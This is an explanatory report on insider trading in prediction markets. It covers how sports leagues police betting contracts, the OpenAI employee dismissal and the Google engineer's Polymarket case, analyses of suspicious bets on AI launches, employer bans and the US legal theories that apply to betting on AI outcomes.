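A league has little power to stop people betting on its games, because anyone can read the final score. The NFL had no agreement with any prediction market, yet $1.8 billion of the $3.3 billion traded on these markets on the first Sunday of the 2026 season was on the NFL. The league gave these figures in a brief to the Supreme Court, which Cohen (2026) describes in *NFL urges the Supreme Court to rule on regulation of prediction markets*.

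A league can identify the bets that worry it and press for their removal. In September 2026 the NFL sent exchanges a list of contracts to avoid. Some were on events that one person could easily manipulate, such as a kicker missing a field goal. Others were on things that people could know in advance, such as a player being traded. The list also included distasteful bets, such as those on fan safety. In October the NBA told sportsbooks to stop taking bets on which player would record the first statistic of a game, on the opening tip-off, and on poor performances by players likely to appear for only a few minutes, which was the kind of bet involved in Jontay Porter's case.

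MLB reached its agreement with Polymarket four months after prosecutors charged Clase and Luis Ortiz over rigged pitches. Under the deal, the two organisations work together to restrict contracts on individual pitches, managers' decisions and umpires' performance, and Polymarket must write protections into its US rulebook. SGI Europe notes that these rules bind only Polymarket's regulated US exchange. The company also lists contracts for users outside the United States, who could in principle still trade on a pitch.

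The leagues' powers vary. A commercial deal doesn't necessarily include a veto, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out in July, but it does give a league a direct way to raise concerns.

| League | Say over prediction market contracts | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| NHL | May reject specific contracts | Fox Sports' *Prediction markets love sports, but the feeling isn't exactly mutual* |
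| NBA | May approve the types of contract on its games | Reynolds |
| MLB | Works with Polymarket to restrict risky contracts | MLB |
| NFL | No agreement, but sends exchanges a list of contracts to avoid | Advisor Perspectives |

Official data also gives a league some leverage. The NBA lets Kalshi and Polymarket use Sportradar's statistics to settle "authorized" contracts, which implies that they can't use the statistics for other contracts. This leverage is stronger for bets on the next play, which need a fast and reliable feed, than for bets on the winner. It is weaker if the data company deals with the exchange directly. Tupikova (2026) reports in *Sportradar Sells Polymarket 300,000 Matches a Year* that, hours after the NFL excluded prediction markets from its data rights, Sportradar expanded its sale of other sports' data to Polymarket, along with integrity services.

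Leagues also run integrity units, whose staff look into suspicious bets and question players and officials. These units depend on outside help. A bookmaker can see a large bet on a reserve player but may not know that the bettor is the player's friend, while the league may know about the friendship but can't see the bet. Kalshi and Polymarket have therefore agreed to share information with the NBA about investigations and suspicious trading.

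The leagues' agreements with the regulator are looser. MLB and the CFTC stated a "clear intent" to share information confidentially and hold regular meetings. Tupikova (2026) reports in *NBA Names Kalshi and Polymarket Partners and Signs CFTC MOU* that the NBA's memorandum with the CFTC does not require either side to share data.

The CFTC can do more than a league to keep a contract off an exchange. An exchange can normally list a new contract by certifying to the agency that the contract follows the rules. *Novig, ProphetX Told to Pause Scorigami, Micro Contract Plans* (Horney, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the CFTC demanded that two smaller exchanges, Novig and ProphetX, not list sports contracts they had certified this way. After the NFL asked the CFTC to ban contracts on players' injuries, Kalshi agreed to drop them at the agency's request.

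### Can a league that profits judge the risks?

The leagues' main defence is that people will bet on their games anyway, so it is better if they do it where the betting is monitored. Scott Kaufman-Ross, who runs the NBA's partnerships, argues that a regulated market gives the league "insight into what's happening". The known cases offer some support, since legal bookmakers and monitoring firms flagged Porter and Ortiz but not Pete Rose or Tim Donaghy, who dealt outside the legal market.

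This evidence is weaker than it looks, because by the prosecutors' account the same monitoring missed Clase for about two years. The leagues' sale of fast data also helps make bets on single pitches practical. The NBA has offered only examples of irregular betting that its system flagged, which can't show how much the system misses.

Critics argue that a league with a share of the proceeds will be slow to object to profitable bets. Yardbarker's *NFL Bans Prediction Markets For ‘Manipulable’ Bets* (2026) accuses the NFL of profiting from "microbetting" (betting on small events within a game) through its shares in Genius, a data company, while opposing bets that one person can fix. The article is hostile in tone, but the incentive it describes is real. Bets on the next play depend on a fast data feed, so a shareholder in a data company has a particular interest in the bets that are easiest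 to fix.

The leagues' responses to rules the CFTC proposed in June 2026 give a rough test of this criticism. The proposal would ban contracts on the next pitch and on officials' decisions, but mostly leave alone those on scores and players' statistics. Front Office Sports' *NBA, MLB Want More Say in Prediction Markets* (2026) compared the comment letters. The NBA, which had no prediction market partner at the time, wrote that the proposal "falls well short", and the NFL was similarly critical. MLB, already in business with Polymarket, called the proposal a "positive first step".

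The critics would predict this, but three leagues are a very small sample. MLB may have been more relaxed because it had already obtained protections through its own contract. It also joined the NBA in demanding that exchanges be required to cooperate with league investigations. The players' unions went further than either league, asking for a complete ban on contracts that one person can manipulate and on all bets that a player will fall short of a statistical target. The NBA's October list covered bets of the second kind only for players with very little playing time.

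Many of the critics also have a financial stake. The American Gaming Association, which called the NHL's deals "deeply troubling", represents casinos and sportsbooks that compete with prediction markets. In April 2026 the research firm Muddy Waters accused Sportradar of supplying illegal bookmakers, according to *Sportradar Group AG Class Action Lawsuit* (2026), a notice from BFA Law, which is pursuing a case against the company. Muddy Waters is a short seller, so it makes money when the shares of companies it criticises fall. Its allegations are unproven, but if they are right, MLB and the NBA own part of a company that profits from the unmonitored betting the leagues say legal markets will replace.

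### When others bet on a ranking

The operator of an AI leaderboard is in a similar position to a league once people start trading on its results. It could sell exchanges the right to use its name, a sponsorship or a fast data feed. Unlike a league, which can't easily make its championship closer, the operator may be able to influence how often the top place changes by choosing when to add a new model or how to count votes. If its income rose with trading, it would have a reason to prefer a volatile ranking to an accurate one. A flat fee would weaken that incentive, though the operator would still want the exchange to renew the deal. Turning down the money would not stop the trading, as the NFL has found.

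A veto over contracts also has both benefits and risks. The operator knows better than an exchange which results a single employee could change and how many people see a score before publication. But it could use a veto to suppress contracts that embarrass it or to favour an exchange that pays it. The NBA has asked for control over contracts on leagues' "competitions and businesses", which goes well beyond protecting games from cheating. MLB asked the CFTC only to let its views "weigh heavily", which would leave the decision with the regulator.

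The NFL's criteria would be very restrictive if applied to AI. People can know a model's launch date in advance, and one executive can change it. A ranking operator's staff may know the night before which model will lead the ranking in the morning. An operator that used its veto strictly would block most of the contracts it might earn money from, so it is hard to see why the same organisation should have both the veto and a share of the income.

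## Have AI company staff bet on their employers' secrets, and what do the companies forbid?

AI has far fewer public cases of insider betting than sport does. OpenAI has dismissed an employee over prediction market trades, and US prosecutors have charged a Google engineer, though his alleged bets were on search rankings, not AI models. Analysts have also found dozens of suspiciously well-timed bets on OpenAI's launches and leadership, but they haven't established who placed them.

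### The dismissal at OpenAI

In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee after investigating their activity on Polymarket and other prediction markets. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, had told staff earlier in the year that the employee "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". Wired described this as the first confirmed case of a large technology company firing someone over such trades. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the report.

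OpenAI did not name the employee or give details of the trades, so the public doesn't know whether the bets were on a model launch, how large they were or whether they won. Sports leagues often disclose more, as Major League Baseball did with Michael Kelly's $99 of bets. OpenAI may have wanted to protect the employee's privacy, and describing the trades could have revealed the secret behind them. It could still have published the amount, which would have shown other staff how small a bet can get someone fired.

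### The charges against a Google engineer

On 27 May 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering against Michele Spagnuolo, a security engineer who had worked at Google since 2014. The CFTC sued him the same day. The allegations remain unproven. In September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, arguing among other things that US commodities law does not cover the Polymarket bets at issue, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

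The bets were on Year in Search, Google's annual list of trending searches. As with a contract on a model launch, the company decides the outcome and some of its staff can see it early. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleged that Spagnuolo found the data in an internal tool with a banner reading "Google Confidential" in red. He had also certified that he understood Google's confidentiality and ethics policies.

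According to the complaint, as described in Edelstein's *Google Engineer Charged In Polymarket Insider Trading Case* (2026), Spagnuolo looked at the data on 15 October 2025, and the next day a Polymarket account called AlphaRaccoon placed its first bets on the list. The account first backed the rapper Kendrick Lamar as the most-searched person, according to Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026), a law firm's summary of the case. On 27 November Spagnuolo looked again and saw that the singer d4vd had overtaken Lamar. The account then bet on d4vd at odds barely above zero.

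Google announced the results on 4 December. By then the account had staked $2,754,092, and it made a profit of about $1.2 million, or 44%. Three-quarters of the money went on bets that three famous people would not come top: $937,688 against Bianca Censori, who is married to Kanye West, $613,587 against Pope Leo XIV and $509,149 against Donald Trump.

*A Google engineer is facing federal charges* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives an average implied probability of about 85% for the Censori bet. This figure makes more sense as the price of No, about 85 cents, which would give a profit of about $165,000. The article suggests instead that traders expected her to win, but then No would have cost about 15 cents and this bet alone would have made $5.3 million. If 85% was the price of No, the account's biggest bet was on an outcome that other traders already thought likely, and the inside information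 mattered mainly because it made it safe to stake nearly a million dollars.

Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, so anyone can follow a wallet (an account for holding cryptocurrency) without knowing who owns it. According to Edelstein, a transfer in November linked Spagnuolo to a wallet that investigators tied to AlphaRaccoon. About $149,980 went from that wallet, through a currency-swapping service, to a payment account he had opened with his Italian identity card. Around the same time, people on Discord and X began to guess that AlphaRaccoon worked at Google, and the username disappeared from the account. After the bets paid out, he allegedly sent about $5 million through a series of swaps and a privacy service, but the earlier transfer had already linked him to the wallet. Spagnuolo presumably understood this risk better than most people, because he had written an early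 open-source tool for analysing Bitcoin transactions.

Prosecutors in such a case need to show that the suspect controlled the account and knew the secret when placing the bets. The transfer helps show that Spagnuolo controlled the account. To show knowledge of the secret, prosecutors can compare the times when Spagnuolo opened the data with the times of the account's bets. If an employee instead hears a launch date in a meeting, there is no such access record to compare.

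Google put Spagnuolo on leave and called the bets "a serious breach of our policies", according to Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* (2026). Google also said the tool was available to all employees, whereas an FBI official said Spagnuolo had "elevated access". If Google is right, any employee could have placed the same bets, and the company could have reduced the risk by letting fewer people see the list. Restricting access is harder with a model launch, because engineers, lawyers, marketing staff and outside partners may all need to know the date.

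### Suspicious bets on OpenAI

In Wired's report on the OpenAI dismissal, an analysis by the financial data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI-related events since March 2023. The events included the release dates of GPT-5, the video generator Sora and OpenAI's web browser. In the 40 hours before the browser launched in October 2025, bets totaling $309,486 on the right outcome came from 13 wallets with no previous trades. In an older example, from November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, and two days later someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return. The bet made more than $16,000, and the wallet was never used for another.

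In December 2025, The Information found a smaller cluster of bets, made within the past week by a handful of Polymarket accounts, that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts made a total of over $13,000.

Unusual Whales looks at the age of an account, its trading history and the significance of the bet, among other factors. Somebody with one secret has good reason to open a new account, make one large bet and stop trading, while ordinary traders are more likely to start small and bet on many things. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* uses a narrower profile. It picks out wallets that trade on very few topics and win more than 75% of their longshot bets, meaning bets of more than $2,500 at prices of 35 cents or less. The profile fits most of the worst cases in earlier press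 coverage, but that coverage was about potential insiders, so the fit does not show how often the profile is right. The profile also would not count AlphaRaccoon's bet against Censori as a longshot if the No side cost 85 cents.

Some uninformed traders will fit such a profile by luck. If prices are fair, a bet at 35 cents wins 35% of the time, and a trader who places three unrelated bets at that price has about a 4% chance of winning them all. Among 1,000 such traders, about 43 would have perfect records. The 13 new wallets and $309,486 are harder to explain by luck, but a fair test would also count the new wallets that bet against the browser launch and lost.

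The browser bets may not have been longshots either. Gizmodo's *Tracking Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Turning Into a Business* describes a new wallet that bet $40,000 on a launch before the end of October and made $7,000. Ignoring fees, that implies a price of about 85 cents per $1 payout. The bet was oddly large for a new account, but at that price a trader with no inside information would expect to win more than four times in five.

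Leaks are another explanation. A journalist, a customer with early access or an employee of a supplier might learn a launch date without working for the AI company, and not all of them would owe it a duty of confidence. Edelstein mentions that the Year in Search page went live five or six hours early before Google took it down. Anyone who saw it could have placed nearly certain bets that afternoon, and their trades would have looked much like an insider's. Altman's return was even less secret, because the press was already reporting talks about it when the new wallet placed its bet.

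The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* found that professional traders and automated wallets appear to follow likely insiders on military contracts. Gizmodo reports that a tool called Insider Finder posted the $40,000 browser bet on X as a possible insider trade, which makes the bet easy to copy. A filter for new accounts should exclude most professionals, because they have long trading histories, but it would not exclude someone who saw the alert and opened an account to copy the bet.

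Even a good filter can flag more innocent wallets than insider wallets. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 new wallets bet on AI launches and 20 of them belong to insiders. A filter that catches 16 of those 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980 would flag 49 innocent wallets, so only about a quarter of the flagged wallets would belong to insiders. The true proportion could be much higher or lower. One person can also own several wallets, so the 60 that Unusual Whales flagged might belong to far fewer than 60 people.

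Unusual Whales also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells judgements about which trades are suspicious. Bloomberg Law's *Race to Unmask Insider Bets in Prediction Markets Is Heating Up* (2026) reported in January that the company had launched a tool to search Polymarket for suspected insider bets. Its chief executive, Matt Saincome, told Wired that "this is happening all over the place". Others can check the figures because the trades are public, but the judgement that the trades are suspicious is the company's own.

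The clusters probably do include some people with inside information, since so many large first bets so close to a launch are hard to explain otherwise, but they don't show how many of those people worked at OpenAI. The company could tell researchers which wallet its former employee used, so they could check whether their filters had caught a confirmed case.

Estimating how much informed trading there is would be easier than identifying who is doing it. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that more than half of the longshot bets on military and defence contracts won, when no more than about 35% should have at fair prices. Researchers could do the same calculation for contracts on AI launches without identifying any insiders. They would need many separate launches, though, because a hundred winning bets on one surprise release are closer to one piece of evidence than to a hundred.

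### What employers forbid

OpenAI's policies forbid staff from using its confidential information for personal gain, including in prediction markets, a spokesperson told Wired. Read literally, the policies allow an employee who relies only on public information to bet on an election, a rival's model or even OpenAI's next launch. Polymarket's rules would still forbid anyone able to influence the launch from betting on it. In *Congratulations you have prediction market policy*, Gaskin (2026) contrasts OpenAI's approach, which United Airlines shares, with the blanket bans that the US Senate and a growing number of state governments have imposed on their employees.

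Google's statement about Spagnuolo implies that it has at least a rule like OpenAI's. In a November 2026 filing, Apple restricted participation in prediction markets by both employees and contractors, according to AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026). It is less clear what Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI forbid. Their confidentiality agreements presumably cover launch dates and unpublished test scores, but staff may not think of a small bet as a breach.

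Lawyers have warned companies about this gap. Cleary Gottlieb's *Betting on Company Information* (2026) notes that companies generally wrote their insider trading policies for shares and other securities, and event contracts usually don't trade as securities. An employee trained only on shares might sincerely believe that a $600 bet on a launch date was allowed. JD Supra's *Prediction Markets Permit Employees to Wager on Anything at Any Time* also warns that existing policies may not give staff adequate notice.

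Some banks have banned staff from trading whole categories of prediction market contracts. In July 2026, a source told Reuters that Goldman Sachs had barred staff from trading contracts on financial markets and political events (*Goldman bans staff from participating in finance, politics prediction markets, source says*, 2026). The policy also covers contracts on specific companies, according to Cohen's *Goldman leads wave of prediction market bans at financial firms* (2026). Staff may still bet on sport and entertainment. Bank of America restricts staff trading in contracts on companies, the economy and financial services, according to The Standard's *Wall Street banks rule on staff betting on prediction markets, sources say*.

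Other banks have narrower or less public rules. JPMorgan Chase forbids trading on confidential information, much as OpenAI does. Morgan Stanley's code of conduct covers prediction markets, but the person who told reporters about it declined to describe the rules. *Could a prediction market bet get you fired by your bank?* (Haque, 2026) reports that by November at least half of the US banks large enough to threaten the financial system limited their employees' personal trades in some way.

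A bank has more reason than most AI companies to ban bets on whole subjects, because its staff hold secrets about many clients and it would struggle to work out which employees knew about which merger. Most staff at an AI company know secrets mainly about their own employer and its partners, so a shorter list of banned bets might be enough.

Film studios are a closer model for launch dates. They have told people not to bet on casting, release dates or studio earnings, according to The A.V. Club's *Hollywood cracking down on industry insiders betting on Kalshi, Polymarket* (2026). For organisations that test AI models, the best comparison may be KBRA, a credit rating agency whose business depends on people trusting its judgement of others. In April 2026 it banned all employees worldwide from prediction markets, according to BriefGlance's *KBRA Bans Staff From Prediction Markets, Citing 'Emerging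 Risks'* (2026).

### How the bans work in practice

These rules differ most in what an employer has to prove.

| Ban | What the employer must show | What staff may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Using secrets | The employee placed the bet, had the information and used it | Bet on any subject using public information |
| Contracts related to the employer | The employee placed the bet, and the contract falls under the ban | Bet on rivals' products, unless the ban includes them |
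| All event contracts | The employee placed the bet | Trade shares and use ordinary bookmakers, unless other rules forbid it |

Under a ban on using secrets, the engineer who knows the launch date and buys contracts at 60 cents can say that the price looked cheap given the company's past releases. The employer may have no way to prove that the secret was the real reason, but it could ease the problem by presuming that anybody on the launch team who bets on the launch has used the secret. English football already puts a similar burden of proof on people whose tips lead to bets.

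A ban on contracts related to the employer applies whatever the engineer's reasons for betting, but it is hard to decide which contracts count. Suppose the engineer also expects the new model to lead a public ranking at the end of the month. Traders currently give a rival company a 70% chance of leading it, so the No side of the rival's contract costs 30 cents. The engineer can buy that and make 70 cents a contract if the new model takes first place, without betting on any contract that mentions their employer. To prevent this, a company's ban would have to cover rankings and competitors' releases as well as the company's own releases.

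A total ban is the easiest to apply, because the employer only has to show that the employee traded. But it also forbids many harmless bets. An AI engineer is unlikely to have inside information about the Oscars, and Goldman evidently decided that bets on sport and entertainment were not worth policing. Staff may also ignore such a broad rule, as the NBA's referees did.

Reuters reports that Goldman may make staff give up their gains from forbidden trades, and that repeated violations can lead to dismissal. Giving up the gains is a weak deterrent by itself. If the employer discovers one bet in ten, an employee who would make $10,000 from a bet that is certain to win still keeps $9,000 on average. The risk of losing a well-paid job is a much stronger deterrent, and OpenAI has shown that it will dismiss people.

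None of these bans does much about friends and family. An engineer can mention a confidential date to somebody else, who then places the bet. The rules of tennis bind relatives directly, but an employer can't bind an employee's sister. It can forbid the employee to tell her, but it then has to prove that the employee did. It also can't punish people at a supplier or testing organisation who learn the date, except through any contract it has with them.

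Anonymous wallets make even a total ban hard to enforce. An employer can ask staff to declare their accounts, but people who intend to cheat will leave one out. Exchanges can check more easily, at least where they know who their customers are. Sidley reported in June 2026 that one leading prediction market would start requiring some users to verify their employer before trading on contracts with a higher risk of insider trading or manipulation. Like the Turkish check on referees, this should catch an engineer who trades under their own name but not one who uses a friend's account.

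## When is it illegal to trade on an AI outcome one knows or controls?

In the United States, betting on an outcome one already knows is not in itself a crime, though an employer can dismiss an engineer for betting on a launch date without going to court. The bet often is a crime if it cheats the company that shared the information in confidence. Courts disagree about whether the main statute covers event contracts, and the first criminal case to test the question went to trial in Manhattan in December 2026.

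### The fraud rule

The Commodity Exchange Act governs futures and other derivatives. Congress added its current anti-fraud provision, Section 6(c)(1), in 2010, and the CFTC put it into effect a year later through Rule 180.1. The rule prohibits intentional or reckless fraud, including deceptive schemes and material lies or half-truths, in connection with a swap, a futures contract or the sale of a commodity. Swaps are a broad class of derivative that the CFTC believes includes event contracts. The agency modelled the rule on the one that US authorities use against insider trading in shares.

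That wording does not mention inside information, but it can cover misappropriation, which means using confidential information for personal trading in breach of a duty to whoever entrusted it. The Supreme Court accepted misappropriation as a basis for liability in share trading in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997). James O'Hagan was a partner in a law firm whose client was planning to take over the food company Pillsbury. He bought Pillsbury shares and options and made more than $4.3 million when the bid became public. He owed no duty to the people who sold to him, but the Court held that he had defrauded his firm and its client by secretly using their information for himself.

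Suppose an engineer buys Yes contracts at 60 cents because the launch is set for the 20th. The government would have to show that the contract was a swap, that the date was not public and that a reasonable trader would have cared about it. It would also have to show that the engineer owed the company a duty of confidence and intentionally or recklessly broke it by trading in secret. Most of this is easy to prove. Traders would plainly care about a date that makes a 60-cent contract almost certain to pay a dollar, and the engineer's employment contract normally includes the duty of confidence.

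The CFTC's civil case against Michele Spagnuolo, the Google engineer accused of betting on the company's search rankings, follows the same steps. According to Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026), the agency alleges that the contracts were swaps, that he owed Google duties of trust and confidentiality, and that he misappropriated its information to trade. The agency is seeking restitution, the return of his profits, civil penalties and a trading ban.

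Misappropriation is a type of fraud, so telling the source of the information about a planned trade is a defence. The Court said in *O'Hagan* that a person who discloses the plan does not deceive the source, though the trade may still break a contract or another law. An engineer who emailed the company's lawyers about the trade before buying would probably lose the job, but the misappropriation charge would be much weaker.

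### Why a company may trade on its own plans

Under a further rule that applies to share trading but not commodity trading, a company's directors and staff must either disclose important news or refrain from trading the company's shares, because they owe a duty to its shareholders. The rule also applies to the company when it buys back its own stock.

Derivatives exist partly so that businesses can trade on what they know about themselves. A farmer who knows the harvest will be poor may buy or sell grain futures without telling anyone, and an airline may buy fuel contracts before it announces new routes. Hedging would cost them more if they had to publish their plans first. Congress therefore barred the CFTC, in Section 6(c)(1), from requiring traders to disclose non-public information, unless silence would make something they have said misleading.

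An AI company that knows its launch has slipped may therefore be able to buy No contracts on its own release date. It might even have a good reason to, since the payout would offset some of the revenue it loses through the delay, though not much with a cap of $25,000 per member, as on Kalshi's GPT-4.5 contract. But if the company tells reporters that the launch is on schedule while it buys No, it has made a misleading statement in connection with the trade, which Rule 180.1 covers.

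Fraud law is more likely to apply to an engineer who trades than to the company itself, even though the company knows more than any single engineer and has far more control over the date. This is because the misappropriation rule protects the owner of a secret, and a company can't misappropriate its own secret. The counterparty loses just as much in either case.

### Are bets on AI swaps?

Gannon Van Dyke, a US special forces master sergeant, went on trial in December. Prosecutors say he helped plan and took part in the raid of 3 January 2026 in which US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. *Opening statements in trial of soldier who allegedly bet* (Fisher, 2026) reports that he allegedly spent about $33,000 on Polymarket contracts, including one on whether Maduro would be out by 31 January, and made more than $400,000. That implies an average price of roughly 8 cents for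 each dollar paid out. He has pleaded not guilty. Sidley's *The First Prediction Market Insider Trading Case* describes the prosecution and the CFTC's parallel civil suit, both announced on 23 April, as apparently the first over insider trading on a prediction market.

Van Dyke's main defence is that he was gambling. The Act's definition of a swap includes a payment that depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet* (Fisher, 2026) describes an October hearing where his lawyer argued that a swap needs a direct connection to an economic outcome, and that bets on Maduro's fall had none. Judge Margaret Garnett asked her to consider Venezuela's oil wealth. The judge also suggested that the alleged crime was mainly the misuse of secrets, and said "the swap is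 just part of it".

Tupikova (2026), in *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*, reports that prosecutors called the contracts "inherently economic" and said they would qualify as swaps even under the test adopted by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Law360's *CFTC Weighs In On Criminal Case Over Soldier's Maduro Bet* reported that the CFTC also got permission to oppose the soldier's motion to dismiss the criminal charges. The agency has its own stake in whether the contracts are swaps, because its authority over a business worth billions of dollars depends on it. Garnett left the question for trial, according to Tupikova (2026), in *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*.

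Nearly every event has some economic consequence. A cup final, for example, increases beer sales. If any consequence is enough, the definition of a swap covers almost every sports bet in the country, which Congress probably did not intend in a law about the financial crisis. But if the event itself must be economic, many contracts now trading on CFTC-regulated exchanges are not swaps. In November 2026, another federal judge in Manhattan ruled that the sports contracts on Novig, a small exchange, were not swaps, according to *Novig Contracts Are Not Swaps, New York Judge Rules* (Tupikova, 2026). That decision does not bind Garnett or the judge in Spagnuolo's case.

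Spagnuolo makes the same argument about Google's list of trending searches, and his version looks stronger. Sidley points out that Maduro's removal could affect world oil prices, while the search list seems to matter mainly to Google's own revenue. Contracts on AI launches are probably closer to the Maduro contracts, because the release of a leading model affects customers, competitors and chip makers, and can move their share prices. A contract on which model leads a public ranking is harder to classify. The ranking may influence which model businesses buy, but a sceptical judge could see it as a contest between products, like a sports match.

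The CFTC is trying to settle the matter by regulation. On 9 October it published a proposal, reproduced in Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Seeks Public Comment On Notice Of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), to include certain event contracts in the definition of a swap. The rule would be of limited help, because judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute since a Supreme Court ruling in 2024, and a new rule can't make past bets criminal. Defence lawyers may cite the proposal as a sign that the definition was unclear when their clients placed their bets.

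### Theft of a secret with no price

Prosecutors can also charge wire fraud, which does not require the contract to be a swap. Wire fraud is a scheme to obtain money or property by deception using electronic communications. For Spagnuolo, it carries up to 20 years in prison, compared with up to 10 for commodities fraud, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York.

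For wire fraud, though, the secret has to be property. In *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a Wall Street Journal columnist who had told a stockbroker what would be in his columns before they appeared. The Court held that the newspaper owned the column's contents and publication schedule and had a right to keep them confidential until publication. An AI company could make a similar argument about its launch schedule.

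The federal appeals court for New York narrowed this idea in 2025. Nathaniel Chastain worked at OpenSea, an online marketplace for digital collectibles, where he chose which items to feature on the home page. He bought some before featuring them and sold them afterwards at a profit. The court overturned his conviction because the trial judge had told the jury it could convict even if the information had no commercial value to OpenSea. In his motion to dismiss, Spagnuolo similarly argues that the search data had no commercial value to Google. Google could reply that Year in Search is a publicity campaign and that a leaked list spoils it.

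Launch dates should pass this test more easily. A company can time a release to overshadow a competitor's, but it loses that advantage if the competitor learns the date. Whether an unpublished test score passes depends more on the particular result. A company may save a record score for its launch announcement, but it would have trouble showing that a mediocre result on a little-known benchmark was a business asset.

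Military secrets raise a related problem, because the government does not sell them. In Hughes Hubbard's *Marc Weinstein Examines Legal Challenges in Prediction Market Insider Trading Case*, an interview about the soldier's case, Weinstein discussed whether such information is property under existing precedents. Van Dyke's lawyers also argued that no one had been defrauded, and asked whom he could pay restitution to.

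Spagnuolo's remaining argument is that US law does not reach his trades, because he is an Italian citizen living in Switzerland who allegedly traded on Polymarket's offshore exchange. Goldstein, Murphy and Benjamin explain in *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach* that US statutes generally do not apply abroad unless Congress clearly says so. For swaps, Congress extended the Act to activity abroad, but only where that activity has a direct and significant connection with US commerce. Prosecutors can point out that Google has its headquarters in California and Polymarket has its in Manhattan, but the defence can answer that neither fact shows where the trades took place.

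The argument matters for AI companies with offices in London or Zurich, where staff may know the same launch dates as colleagues in San Francisco. Defendants can dispute location even in a domestic case. Days before his trial, Van Dyke, who was based in North Carolina, argued that prosecutors could not connect his alleged crimes to New York, according to ABC News' *Soldier who placed Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* (2026).

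Spagnuolo's argument that the bets were not swaps would defeat the commodities charge but might leave the wire fraud charge in place, while his argument that the data was worthless to Google would do the reverse. He would probably need both arguments, or a broad ruling on geography, to defeat all the charges. An engineer charged over a model launch would have weaker versions of both arguments.

### Auditors, editors and candidates

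Press reports in September 2026 said that an employee of the accounting firm KPMG faced charges over bets on the firm's audit clients. This is the closest parallel yet to an AI evaluator who bets on a client's model, because auditors are also outsiders to whom companies give access for an assessment. As in *O'Hagan*, the confidential information belongs to the client, and the trader may betray both the client and the employer.

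Exchanges have handled smaller cases themselves. In February 2026 Kalshi announced that it had punished a video editor who worked for the YouTube star MrBeast. The editor had bet about $4,000 on contracts about MrBeast's videos, and his success at long odds had drawn attention. Kalshi made him give up $5,397.58 in profit, fined him $15,000 and suspended him for two years. It also punished a candidate for governor of California who had bet about $200 on his own candidacy. He had to give up $246.36, pay a $2,000 fine and stay off the exchange for five years.

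The candidate made the smaller bet but received the longer suspension. Kalshi may have thought it worse to bet on an event the bettor can influence than on one the bettor only knows about, although a candidate who bets on himself has reason to try to win anyway. The editor's fine would not deter everyone, because someone who expects to make $5,400 if undetected and lose $15,000 if caught still profits on average unless the chance of being caught is above about 26%.

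After Kalshi closed these two cases, the CFTC's enforcement division issued an advisory on prediction markets, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The division reminded exchanges of their duty to watch for abuse and traders that the agency could bring cases over the same conduct. Two months later, the CFTC sued Van Dyke.

### What the exchanges forbid

An exchange's rules can go further than fraud law because traders agree to them when they open an account. Kalshi forbids members to trade on a contract if they have material non-public information about it or can influence its outcome. This rule and Polymarket's ban on people with influence both prohibit the head of an AI company's release team from betting on the launch even if the date is already public, because the date could still change.

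Rules against trading on outcomes one can influence are easier to apply than rules against trading on inside information, because a job title is often enough evidence. It is less clear how much influence is too much. A chief executive can change a launch date, and so can an engineer who refuses to approve a component. A customer who threatens to cancel a large order might also delay the launch, but nobody would call the customer an insider. A sensible rule would cover only people who have a role in making the decision, though an exchange may not learn of that role until after the bet pays out.

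In 2026, Kalshi introduced employment disclosures, so it can block traders who name OpenAI as their employer from trading contracts on OpenAI's releases. Someone who lies on the form leaves evidence of deception that prosecutors could use. But the name of an evaluator's employer may not show that the evaluator has inside information. An exchange would need to know that a small non-profit tests a company's unreleased models, and the company may have asked the non-profit to keep that secret.

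Breaking an exchange's rules is not automatically a crime. Judge Garnett noted that everyone who uses Polymarket agrees not to bet on inside information, but breaking a promise is ordinarily a breach of contract. To prove fraud, prosecutors would generally have to show that the trader never meant to keep the promise. An exchange can close the trader's account and take back any profits still in it. Recovering money the trader has withdrawn is much harder, especially if it went to an anonymous wallet.

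People who control an event can also commit manipulation, which the Commodity Exchange Act prohibits separately. Usually, a manipulator creates an artificial price, for example by buying up most of the available supply of a commodity. An engineer who delays a launch to win a bet doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because the price of No rises to a dollar only after the launch really is late, so the price is accurate. Prosecutors would probably prefer to charge the engineer with defrauding the employer by sabotaging its product. They could not use the federal sports bribery statute, because neither a launch nor a benchmark is a sporting contest.

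### Unfinished rules

The CFTC approved three sets of measures within two weeks in late 2026, none of which changes the law on insider trading. On 23 November it issued a final rule on data reporting for certain event contracts on which traders put up their full possible loss in advance, according to Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts* (2026). On 3 December it proposed limits on how exchanges market themselves to the public, such as restrictions on undisclosed payments to influencers, "risk-free" bonuses and funding accounts by credit card.

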